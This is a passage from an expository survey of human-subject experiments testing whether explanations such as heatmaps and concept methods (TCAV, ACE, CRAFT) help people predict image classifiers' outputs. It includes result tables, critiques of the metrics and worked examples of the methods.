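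The bigger problem is comparing Utility across tasks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible Utility is 1 divided by the baseline accuracy. That is 1.62 for the huskies but only 1.33 for the leaves, where the baseline group did better. A perfect explanation of the leaf classifier would therefore score lower than Grad-CAM did on the huskies. SmoothGrad had a higher Utility on the huskies (1.20) than on the leaves (1.13), but it removed a smaller share of the baseline group's errors on the huskies, about 32% compared with 40%.

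Utility also has a floor. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a heatmap that reduced everyone to guessing would still have a Utility of 0.81 on the huskies. A score of 0.9 can therefore mean that people learned hardly anything, even though it looks only mildly disappointing.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The table gives each group's accuracy averaged over the three sessions, with the published Utility score in brackets. An asterisk marks a method that did significantly better than the baseline.

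| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13)* | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11)* | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20)* | 85.0% (1.13)* | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
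| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |

For the huskies, Colin and colleagues used Inception, the network the 2016 classifier was built on, and biased it with a similar set of photographs. All six heatmap methods raised the average score. An analysis of variance found larger differences between the groups than chance would likely produce (F(7, 234) = 9.19, p < 0.001). Three methods did significantly better than no explanation: SmoothGrad (p = 0.034), Occlusion (p = 0.01) and, by the widest margin, Grad-CAM (p < 0.001).

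This result gives much better evidence than the 2016 study that explanations help people when a model relies on a background shortcut. The shortcut was also harder to spot than it sounds. Without heatmaps, people scored only about 12 points above guessing, even after studying up to 15 examples of a model that decides by snow and grass. A better explanation could still improve on Grad-CAM, since the group that used it got more than one prediction in six wrong.

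The leaf task instead tested whether people could pick up a strategy that a model had discovered. The model sorted leaves into two plant families, Betulaceae (which includes birches) and Celastraceae (which includes spindle trees). Colin and colleagues chose these families because their leaves cannot be told apart by shape, so participants would have to rely on details such as the veins and the edge of the leaf. The groups again differed significantly (F(7, 232) = 4.29, p < 0.001). Saliency (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03) beat the baseline.

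Saliency, one of the weakest methods on the huskies, was one of the two best on the leaves. This ranking is weak evidence that fine-grained maps suit leaf veins and coarse ones suit snow, because five of the six methods scored between 82.6% and 85.0%. Less than one percentage point separates Integrated Gradients, which counts as significant, from Grad-CAM and Occlusion, which do not. SmoothGrad is the only method that passed the test on both tasks, and Colin and colleagues call it the most useful overall.

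It is also unclear what the participants in the leaf task had learned. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that they learned to classify the leaves themselves because the heatmaps highlighted useful features. If the model is usually right, someone who can classify leaves can usually predict its answers without knowing anything specific to the model. That skill would be useful, perhaps more so to a botanist than understanding the model, but it would not help anyone foresee the model's mistakes.

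On the leaves, practice partly made up for not having heatmaps. The baseline group improved from 70.1% to 78.6% over the three sessions, and the average lead of the six heatmap groups shrank from about 11 points to fewer than 5. On the huskies, the average lead was about 12 points in the first session and 13 in the last. Seeing more examples there did little to reveal the background rule.

Colin and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.089 for the huskies, which they call medium, and 0.042 for the leaves, which they call small. Each is the share of the total variation in scores associated with the group a person was in. The usual formula gives 0.22 and 0.11 for the same F values. The published figures are probably lower because the total includes variation in each person's scores between sessions. If so, they understate how much the groups differed.

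For the foxes, Colin and colleagues used an unmodified ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and chose two classes that it often got wrong, kit fox and red fox. Participants had to predict when the model would be wrong. No heatmap helped (F(7, 233) = 1.26, p > 0.05). A group of 30 can be too small to detect a useful effect. On the huskies, for example, Integrated Gradients raised accuracy by 9.5 points, but the increase was not significant. Group size does not explain the fox result well, though, because five of the six methods averaged below the baseline and Saliency only matched it. Grad-CAM, the best method on the huskies, had the lowest average of all.

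### Why the heatmaps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues looked at three possible reasons. One was that the fox heatmaps might be unfaithful, so that people learned a rule the model did not use. They measured faithfulness with the Deletion metric, which removes the pixels a heatmap ranks highest and records how quickly the model's score falls. The fox heatmaps were not noticeably less faithful than the others. Across methods, the more faithful heatmaps were, if anything, less useful to people. Some of the methods that helped people least on the huskies and leaves scored among the best on Deletion.

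Colin and colleagues call this rather alarming for the field, since researchers routinely use such metrics to choose between methods. The result may also reflect a fault in the metric. Deletion has to fill the removed pixels with something, and the choice affects the result, as it does for LIME. Another common metric, Insertion, starts from an empty picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. The faster the classifier's score climbs, the better the result. Fel, a co-author of the study, reports both metrics for a different network on ImageNet. Of the six methods in the prediction test, Occlusion and Grad-CAM do worst on Deletion, with 0.100 and 0.073 (lower is better), and best on Insertion, with 0.266 and 0.232 (higher is better). They were also the two most useful methods on the Husky versus Wolf task. If the study had measured faithfulness with Insertion, its relation to usefulness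 might therefore have looked quite different. Still, the prediction test shows that a good Deletion score doesn't guarantee a useful heatmap.

Visual complexity, which can make heatmaps hard to read, cannot explain why the fox heatmaps failed, because they were no more complicated than the rest. Colin and colleagues roughly measured complexity by how well each heatmap compresses as a JPEG file, since a few smooth blobs compress better than scattered specks. On the huskies, simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful, and the simplest method was the best, so complexity may help explain why Grad-CAM did so well with snow. On the leaves, the pattern was inconclusive.

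Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that heatmaps show which part of an image a model relies on, but not what it detects there. If the heatmaps for both kinds of fox are red on the ears, the viewer still cannot predict the model's output for the next fox. Heatmaps that highlight the background of the husky and wolf images are easier to use, because anyone can tell snow from grass.

To test this idea, Colin and colleagues measured how alike the regions highlighted by each method looked across the two classes. They used LPIPS, a measure that approximates human judgments of similarity with a neural network. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the heatmaps were, and on the foxes the similarity was high for every method. They suggest that heatmaps may stop helping beyond a certain degree of similarity, however faithful or simple the heatmaps are.

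The paper's figures do not support a sharp cut-off in similarity. In the appendix, Colin and colleagues give a similarity of 0.411 for Integrated Gradients on the leaves, where it helped. The lowest figure for the foxes is 0.378, for a method that did not help. There might still be a looser link between similarity and whether a method helps, but the evidence for it is thin. Six methods on three tasks make 18 points on a chart, but the six points for each task share the same pictures, model and baseline group, so the pattern depends mostly on differences between just three tasks.

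The tasks also differ in many ways besides similarity. The husky model had a planted shortcut, so one simple rule covers nearly everything it does. The fox model came from ordinary training, and its mistakes may have a dozen unrelated causes, such as an odd pose or poor light, in which case 15 examples would not be enough to learn them with any kind of explanation. Colin and colleagues did not show that anybody could do well on the fox task. In their favour, the baseline groups scored about the same on the two tasks (61.6% and 59.9%), so the foxes were not simply harder for people working without help.

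In his 2024 thesis, Fel also leaves open the possibility that the trouble lies in the model, which may use features that people don't naturally notice or have no words for. He and his co-workers therefore trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important, and found that this also made the networks more accurate. If the trouble does lie in the model, naming the features of a network without this training might not help much, because some of the names would mean nothing to the reader.

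On their project page, Colin and colleagues argue that attribution methods alone cannot overcome the failure on the foxes. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it, because no group received information about what the model detected. One way to isolate the cause would be to train two husky classifiers, one that uses snow and one that uses ear shape, and test people on both with the same photographs. If heatmaps helped with the snow and not with the ears, the difference could not come from the animals or the photographs. A more direct test would be to give people concept explanations on the original fox task and see whether those explanations beat the baseline, which heatmaps did not.

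## What heatmaps, similar examples and placebos did for prediction

Heatmaps had done little for people studying an ordinary network even before the test with foxes. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues tested heatmaps on a network that recognises everyday objects, and the heatmaps helped participants make less than one extra correct prediction in fourteen. Other researchers have tried similar pictures, lists of influential words and meaningless explanations. Concept explanations would have to do better than all of these, and better than simple rules such as assuming that the model is always right. Such rules sometimes predicted the model's answers better than the participants did.

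### Expecting the model to be right

The network in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues could report any of 20 kinds of object in a photograph, and several at once. The 64 participants predicted whether it would report a cat in seven test photographs and a horse in seven others. With each test photograph, they saw 12 training photographs that the network treated as similar, along with its outputs for those 12. The network had correctly reported the animal in six of them, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 training photographs, but not for the test photograph.

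People predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly with heatmaps and 55.1% without them (p = 0.045), or about 8.5 versus 7.7 out of 14 photographs. Showing the network's numerical scores had no significant effect, and neither heatmaps nor scores made people more confident.

Answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%, better than both groups, because the network classified 10 of the 14 test photographs as containing the animal, six correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could not know that proportion, but they could see that the network had classified nine of every 12 examples that way.

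Many of them seem to have looked for the animal themselves and assumed that the network would find it too:

| What the network did | Participants who predicted it |
|---|---|
| Correctly reported the animal | 79.4% |
| Reported an animal that was not there | 46.9% |
| Missed the animal | 36.7% |

Participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of the test photographs. Predicting the correct label is a sensible habit with an unfamiliar classifier, since most classifiers are right most of the time. It hurt participants' predictions here because the researchers had deliberately included eight errors among the 14 photographs. The researchers report these figures for all participants together, so it is unclear whether heatmaps weakened the habit.

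The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Things that a heatmap could point to, such as ears or legs, made up 54.6% of these features without heatmaps and 83.9% with them. People who saw heatmaps of horses mentioned legs, tails and bellies more often, and the background and colours less often.

Noticing that the legs mattered did not help people much in predicting the network's answer for the next horse, and Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons. A person who knows that legs matter still doesn't know how far the score would drop if a fence hid them. The network may also respond to contrast or brightness, which a heatmap cannot highlight because they are properties of the whole picture. Heatmaps were especially uninformative about misses, which often happen because evidence is absent, since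 a heatmap marks only the evidence that is present. The researchers recommended adding a global measure, such as how much a nose generally counts towards "cat". This would be a concept explanation, though they did not test one.

### Four similar pictures

Another way to explain an output is to show other pictures that the classifier treats as similar. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tried this with a classifier that sorted photographs into baseball and not baseball, with the second category mostly showing other sports. The 149 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each saw 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For each photograph, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label, and then saw the classifier's actual label. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours, the pictures closest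 to it on a map built from the classifier's internal features.

| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw neighbours | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Saw neighbours from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The difference in the last block is significant (p < 0.0001), but the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so someone who always predicted that it would be right would have scored 14. The group without neighbours averaged below 14 despite feedback after every photograph, and the group with neighbours averaged barely above it.

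These participants had the opposite problem from those who studied the cats and horses. They expected the classifier to make errors but often predicted them for the wrong images, and they would have done better to assume it was always right.

People also saw the neighbours next to the photograph whose label they were predicting, so the neighbours could leak the label. If three of the four neighbours show baseball, "baseball" is a good guess even for someone who has no idea what the classifier looks for. Glasgow and colleagues found that the neighbours helped most on photographs where they matched the classifier's output, and did harm where few of them matched. We would expect this if people were simply counting the neighbours' labels. The experiment had no later round without neighbours, so we cannot tell whether anyone learned a rule they could apply to new pictures.

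Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. Their own labels were 98.9% correct in the first block, but 92.4% and 93.4% correct once the neighbours appeared, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of those who saw neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of the others. An explanation can therefore change a person's own answer as well as their prediction of the model's, so we can't treat their own answer as a fixed starting point for that prediction.

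### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, chose test items so that participants could not predict a model's output better than chance by naming the correct label. Half of the items were model errors, split evenly between the two possible outputs. One model judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to judge whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers.

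The experiment used two kinds of prediction. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do after a few words or details had changed.

The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed influential words or details with their weights. Anchor gave a condition under which the output would almost certainly stay the same. Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that would flip the output. Prototype showed the case most similar to the input from a set of typical cases. Composite combined the other four.

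The most notable results were LIME's gain of 11.3 percentage points in accuracy on the income data (p = 0.014) and Prototype's gain of 9.5 points on the counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). In the forward test, which more closely matches the husky task, none of the five methods made a significant difference, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 5.7. Composite explanations did no better than single ones.

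Even the two positive results are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons by grouping the same answers in two ways, and about one in 20 would fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. But most estimates have a margin of error of around ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Students in the forward test also had to remember the examples while predicting, unlike participants in the husky task, who could look back at them.

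A correct explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. In one test item, the model rated a review as positive, and Anchor's rule for that output was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for an edited review that said "teary" instead. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help them. Similarly, a rule that snow leads to "wolf" wouldn't help people predict the output for a husky on sand.

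The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. Asking people which explanation they find clearest is much easier than running a prediction test, but it doesn't seem to be a substitute.

### What a placebo reveals

Colin and colleagues made their control heatmaps without using the model. Researchers often call this kind of control a placebo explanation, by analogy with the sugar pill in a drug trial.

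Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a much larger experiment with placebos. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of models that estimate the price of Airbnb listings, and asked which would be more accurate in the real world. This did not test whether people could predict a model's output. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse.

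Each model came with a bar chart of the features that most affected its estimates, such as the number of bedrooms. One group's bars showed random numbers in the same style. Two groups saw the weights of simple formulas called ridge and lasso regression, and another saw the output of SHAP, a popular method that gives each feature a share of the credit for an estimate. The smaller dataset had 19 features, and the larger one added eight more.

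| Correct choices | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random bars contain no information about which model is better, yet people who saw them chose correctly 60.2% of the time on the larger dataset. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants picked the model with the lower error on the screen, although the instructions warned against this. Doing so would have given the right answer in six of the ten comparisons on the larger dataset and five of ten on the smaller one, which nearly matches the placebo results.

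SHAP's 69.5% is nearly 20 points above guessing but only about nine above the placebo, and on the smaller dataset its gain over the placebo is only three points. The Ridge group scored 13.5 points below the placebo group on the larger dataset, so people can do worse with a real explanation than with a meaningless one. These figures do not apply to prediction tests, because a person might spot the weaker model without being able to predict any of its estimates. Prediction tests still need a placebo, though, because people in either kind of experiment can score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

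### What people read into a heatmap

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, a method for scoring how much a chosen concept matters to a class. It also includes an often-cited experiment on heatmaps. The researchers collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They trained several networks, varying how often the caption was wrong. A network whose training captions were always right could rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they checked whether its accuracy dropped on pictures without captions.

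Fifty people on Mechanical Turk then looked at heatmaps from two of these networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random captions. For each class, they saw four pictures with heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For the cab class, the network trained with correct captions relied mainly on the picture, but participants thought the caption mattered more.

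This failure is striking because the cue was as simple as snow and the two candidates were in separate parts of the image. But nobody judged the networks without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the heatmaps misled people or just failed to inform them. Participants also rated importance instead of predicting outputs.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) retells the experiment and says that people almost always identified the right source when they saw TCAV scores instead of heatmaps. The original paper doesn't report a group that was shown TCAV scores. Its researchers compared the scores with the networks' measured behaviour and found a close match, which is evidence that the scores were faithful, but they did not test whether people could use them.

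Poor heatmaps could explain these disappointing results, but more recent work suggests that even perfect ones have limits. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted whether a simulated AI would label line charts A or B. Every chart contained a peak (A) or a valley (B) at a random place among other bumps of similar size, and a heatmap marked the important stretch. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heatmap stayed visible, but it did not give away the answer because it marked only the location, and participants still had to tell whether the shape there was a peak or a valley.

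The researchers shifted the heatmaps by set amounts, so that they covered all or only part of the true stretch:

| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accurate heatmaps helped, since people given badly placed ones did little better than chance. But even with perfect heatmaps, some participants scored very high while others stayed close to chance. The low scorers had been shown where to look in every chart but had not worked out what to look for. This supports the diagnosis Colin and colleagues gave for the foxes, though the charts were much simpler than photographs. Some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, so describing a rule and applying it are separate skills.

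Heatmaps may even distract people from a simple rule. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people with machine learning experience whether blurring part of a photograph would change the output of a bus and train detector. Blurring did not change the output when the detector had found no bus or train in the original photograph. Of those who worked without heatmaps, 83.3% mentioned this pattern afterwards, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. The published percentages suggest groups of only about six people, so this is weak evidence. No heatmap significantly improved predictions, not even an artificial one designed to reveal the answer.

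### Reviews of the evidence

No meta-analysis appears to pool the results of prediction tests. The closest is Müller's (2024) review, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, which covers 68 user studies on heatmaps for images. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% found at least one benefit, 70% found at least one null result and 30% found at least one harmful effect. These percentages overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Each study counts equally, whether it had 20 participants or 700, and only about half of all the studies reported any statistical analysis.

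Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output or spotting its bias, from tasks in which people classify the image themselves with the AI's help. Heatmaps helped more often in tasks about the AI, mostly where the AI was wrong. When people classified images themselves, the benefits appeared mostly where the AI was right. The choice of heatmap method made little difference across the studies, so Grad-CAM's large lead on the huskies may not be typical.

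*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles in which people made a decision with help from an AI. It covers only the second kind of task, but with many types of data. People who received the AI's answer and an explanation did better than people without any help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who received the AI's answer alone was only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Without the studies at high risk of bias, this smaller advantage fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

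Haag deliberately excluded experiments on predicting a model, so 0.09 does not measure how much explanations help with that task. Someone advised by a highly accurate AI can do well by following it blindly, which leaves the explanation little to add. In a prediction test, people don't see the model's answer and have to work it out.

### Why the results differ so much

One difference is the share of model errors in the test. With two possible outputs, always naming the correct label scores 100% minus that share, which makes the tasks easier to compare:

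| Task | Score for always naming the correct label | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and horses | 43% | 55.1% | 60.7% |
| Baseball, last block | 70% | 64% | 71.5% |
| Reviews and incomes, forward test | 50% | 69.7% | 75.4% (LIME, not significant) |
| Husky or wolf | 50% | 61.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |

An explanation has more chances to help when the classifier makes many errors in the test, which fits Müller's finding that benefits are concentrated on the AI's errors. The gain on the huskies would probably shrink in a test with few errors. But many errors alone are not enough to produce a gain, since the fox task had just as many.

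The husky task is also unusual in having a single, obvious cue, whereas a network that recognizes cats may combine ears, fur, outline and lighting. But the captions are a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation, since they show that people misread the heatmaps even though the cue was large and easy to name.

The number of classes probably matters as well. In pilot tests, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that participants became very confused when the object they were asked about kept changing, and learned little about any one class. They therefore used only two of their network's 20 classes. The husky classifier had only two classes, so people learned something about both from every example. None of these experiments varied only the number of classes, so they can't show how much of the difference it explains.

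Finally, Baer and colleagues chose line charts because image tasks let participants fall back on intuition, which can make up for a poor explanation or hide the effect of a good one. In the husky task, an explanation that only persuaded people to stop naming the animal would end a misleading habit, but they would still need the snow rule to predict better than chance.

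## Concept explanations enter the test: ACE and CRAFT in 2023

A concept explanation can reveal the snow rule almost directly by showing squares of snow next to a large weight for "wolf". In *CRAFT*, a paper that appeared at a computer vision conference in 2023, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) measured how much this helps. They repeated Colin and colleagues' prediction test on the same huskies, leaves and foxes, using concept explanations from their own method, CRAFT, and from an older one, ACE. As far as they knew, nobody had systematically compared concepts with heatmaps before.

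People who studied the full CRAFT explanations predicted about 94% of the husky classifier's outputs, well above the 82.5% for the best heatmap. On the foxes, every group that saw concepts did worse than people who had seen no explanation. Both findings depend on comparisons with participants from the earlier study.

### TCAV and ACE

Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. If a layer produces 500 numbers, each picture is a point in a space with 500 dimensions, and pictures that share a feature such as stripes often lie in a similar direction. Below, g(x) stands for the activations of picture x at a chosen layer, and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for one class.

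TCAV, the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, starts with a concept that a person proposes. To test "snow", the person collects perhaps 30 snowy pictures and a set of random ones. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations, and the direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, v, represents snow. The sensitivity S(x) is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move along v:

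S(x) = lim (ε → 0) of [h(g(x) + εv) − h(g(x))] / ε = ∇h(g(x)) · v

TCAV score = number of pictures in the class with S(x) > 0, divided by the number of pictures in the class

A TCAV score of 0.9 for snow and "wolf" means a small step towards snow raises the "wolf" score for 90% of wolf pictures. Even a random set of pictures gives some direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. On two widely used networks, the method confirmed some unsurprising links, such as red with fire engines and Siberian huskies with dog sleds.

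TCAV can only test for snow if somebody has already thought of snow. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, looks for candidates automatically. It cuts the pictures of one class into segments, enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture and fills the space around it with a fixed value. It then sorts the segments into groups with similar activations, using a standard procedure called k-means that minimises

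Σ ‖g(sᵢ) − c(i)‖², summed over all segments

where sᵢ is a segment and c(i) is the centre of its group. ACE drops unrepresentative groups, such as those whose segments all come from one picture, and ranks the rest by TCAV score.

Fel and colleagues object that ACE can put a segment in only one group, so a segment containing both snow and fur must count as one or the other. They also point out that the filling around a segment can affect the network's response, a problem ACE shares with LIME.

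### How CRAFT finds concepts

For the class "wolf", CRAFT works as follows:

1. Collect pictures that the model labels "wolf", whatever animal they show. For a snow-biased model, these include huskies on snow.
2. Cut random rectangular crops from them and enlarge each crop to full size. This needs no filling, and many networks saw crops during training.
3. Run the first part of the network on every crop and write the activations into a table A, with one row per crop.
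4. Split A into two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers.
5. Rank the resulting concepts by how much each one affects the "wolf" score.
6. For any single photograph, draw a separate heatmap for each concept.

The fourth step is non-negative matrix factorisation:

(U, W) = argmin over U ≥ 0, W ≥ 0 of ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

The expression ‖A − UWᵀ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between A and its reconstruction. Each column of W holds the activation pattern of one concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts throughout.

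### A worked example with snow and fur

Imagine a layer with only three activations. The first responds to flat white areas, the second to hairy texture and the third to anything pale. Four crops give this table:

| Crop | Activations (row of A) | Amount of snow (U) | Amount of fur (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow only | 4, 0, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur only | 0, 6, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Half snow, half fur | 2, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
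| Half snow, half dark sky | 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two columns of W are (4, 0, 2) for snow and (0, 6, 2) for fur. The third crop is 0.5 × (4, 0, 2) + 0.5 × (0, 6, 2) = (2, 3, 2), and the other rows work out in the same way. With real activations, the match is approximate. The method doesn't output the labels "snow" and "fur", so a viewer has to look at the crops with the largest amounts of each concept and work out what they have in common.

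Banning negative numbers makes the patterns easy to picture. Without the ban, the patterns (2, 3, 2) and (2, −3, 0) would fit the table just as well, since adding them gives snow and subtracting the second from the first gives fur. But the second pattern roughly means "snow minus fur", which no crop could show. When concepts can only be added, each tends to be something a picture can contain. The method may still find different concepts when run again. Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs, but they acknowledge that nothing guarantees a unique answer.

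To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each one by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score Y. After many repetitions it computes the total Sobol index, a measure from a branch of statistics called sensitivity analysis:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y), where Y = h((U ⊙ M)Wᵀ)

M is the list of random multipliers, M₋ᵢ is the same list without the multiplier for concept i, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The index is the share of the variation in Y that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are held fixed.

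Suppose the "wolf" score is the first activation plus the third. In the half-and-half crop, snow contributes 0.5 × (4 + 2) = 3 and fur contributes 0.5 × (0 + 2) = 1, so Y = 3M(snow) + M(fur). Variance grows with the square of each contribution, so the ratio is 9 to 1 and the indices are 0.9 for snow and 0.1 for fur. TCAV would give both concepts the top score of 1, because more of either raises the "wolf" score in every picture and TCAV doesn't measure by how much.

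The index also handles concepts that work only in combination, which LIME's weighted sums cannot do. If the network needed both snow and fur to output "wolf", so that Y = M(snow) × M(fur), each concept would get an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The two add up to more than 1 because their joint effect counts towards both. But the index has no sign. If fur lowered the "wolf" score, so that Y = 3M(snow) − M(fur), the indices would still be 0.9 and 0.1, and a viewer could not tell whether fur raised or lowered the score.

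To explain a new photograph, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the amounts that best reproduce the photograph's activations. For example, activations of (3, 1.5, 2) give 0.75 snow and 0.25 fur. A heatmap method such as Grad-CAM can then show which pixels account for the snow rather than for the label. Grad-CAM requires the rate at which the amount of snow changes with the activations. Because CRAFT finds the amounts by search rather than from a formula, Fel and colleagues derive this rate from the conditions that hold at the best fit, a technique called implicit differentiation.

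Their opening example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard network labelled "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow. Someone testing that network with TCAV probably wouldn't have proposed ski trousers as a concept. In his thesis, Fel describes a stranger case, in which a network that recognises signal lights relied mainly on a distortion at the edges of the picture to identify white signals. Heatmaps had already made him suspicious of the edges.

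Fel and colleagues also ran two checks that did not involve the prediction test. When they applied the method to a network with random weights, the concepts changed drastically, unlike some heatmaps, and mostly grouped crops by colour. Removing concepts in order of their Sobol index also lowered the class score faster than removing them by TCAV score.

It is less clear whether people can recognise the concepts. If a concept is hard to make out, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factor them again at an earlier layer. To test whether this helps, Fel and colleagues asked 73 volunteers to find the odd one out among five crops, four of which shared a concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. People without machine learning experience were right 61.1% of the time with the original concepts and 67.0% with the finer ones (p = 0.043). Experts were right 70.2% and 74.8%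 of the time, but the difference was not significant. The concepts are clearly more than random groupings, but even the experts missed the odd one out in at least a quarter of cases.

### What the participants predicted

The prediction test had three new conditions. One group saw the full CRAFT explanation, consisting of the ranked concepts for each class and maps locating them in each training photograph. A second group saw only the ranked concepts, and a third saw the concepts from ACE. As in the original protocol, nobody saw explanations for the test photographs. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three sessions, with the Utility score in brackets:

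| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heatmap | 82.5% (1.34), Grad-CAM | 85.0% (1.13), SmoothGrad | 60.0% (1.00), Saliency |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, global concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| Full CRAFT | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

On the huskies, the full CRAFT group scored 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% in the three sessions. Its 32 members made 224 predictions per session, so they got only six wrong in the second. CRAFT's Utility of 1.53 was also close to the task's maximum of 1.62. The first session is the most striking, because after five examples with explanations, people already did far better than the baseline group did after fifteen without them (62.9%). They must have learned most of the rule right away from the explanations rather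 than by comparing photographs, as a good global explanation should allow.

CRAFT's advantage was smaller on the leaves, and it fell from 16 points to 7 with practice. The CRAFT group's accuracy stayed at about 86% throughout, while the baseline group kept improving. Full CRAFT beat the best heatmap by only about one point.

Full CRAFT was 12 points ahead of the best heatmap on the huskies and about 8 points behind it on the foxes. If the main benefit of concepts were to show what the model sees as well as where, they should have added least on the huskies, where location alone is nearly enough to identify the snow, and most on the foxes.

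### Concepts, maps, or a summary of many pictures

Comparing CRAFT's global-only condition with ACE helps to show where the husky gain came from, because both give people ranked concepts without maps, in a similar format. CRAFT's concepts scored 14 points higher than ACE's on the huskies and 6 points higher on the leaves. The methods differ in how they cut up the pictures, group the pieces and rank the results, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

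Comparing global-only CRAFT with full CRAFT shows what the maps added. Grad-CAM can stand in for maps without concepts, since Fel and colleagues used it to make the concept maps in their published examples. The husky results then fall into a square:

| | No concepts | Ranked concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 61.6% (baseline) | 84.8% (global only) |
| Maps | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | 94.5% (full CRAFT) |

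Concepts alone raised accuracy by 23 points and maps alone by 21. Together they raised it by 33 points, less than the sum of 44, but a 44-point gain would have taken accuracy past 100%. We therefore cannot tell whether concepts and maps convey much the same information or whether accuracy was too close to 100% to rise much further.

Ranked concepts alone were only about two points better than Grad-CAM. Each Grad-CAM map explains one photograph, while the ranked concepts summarise many, so some of the benefit credited to concepts may come from that summarising. A useful comparison would show people the hottest patches from the heatmaps of many "wolf" pictures, without factorisation.

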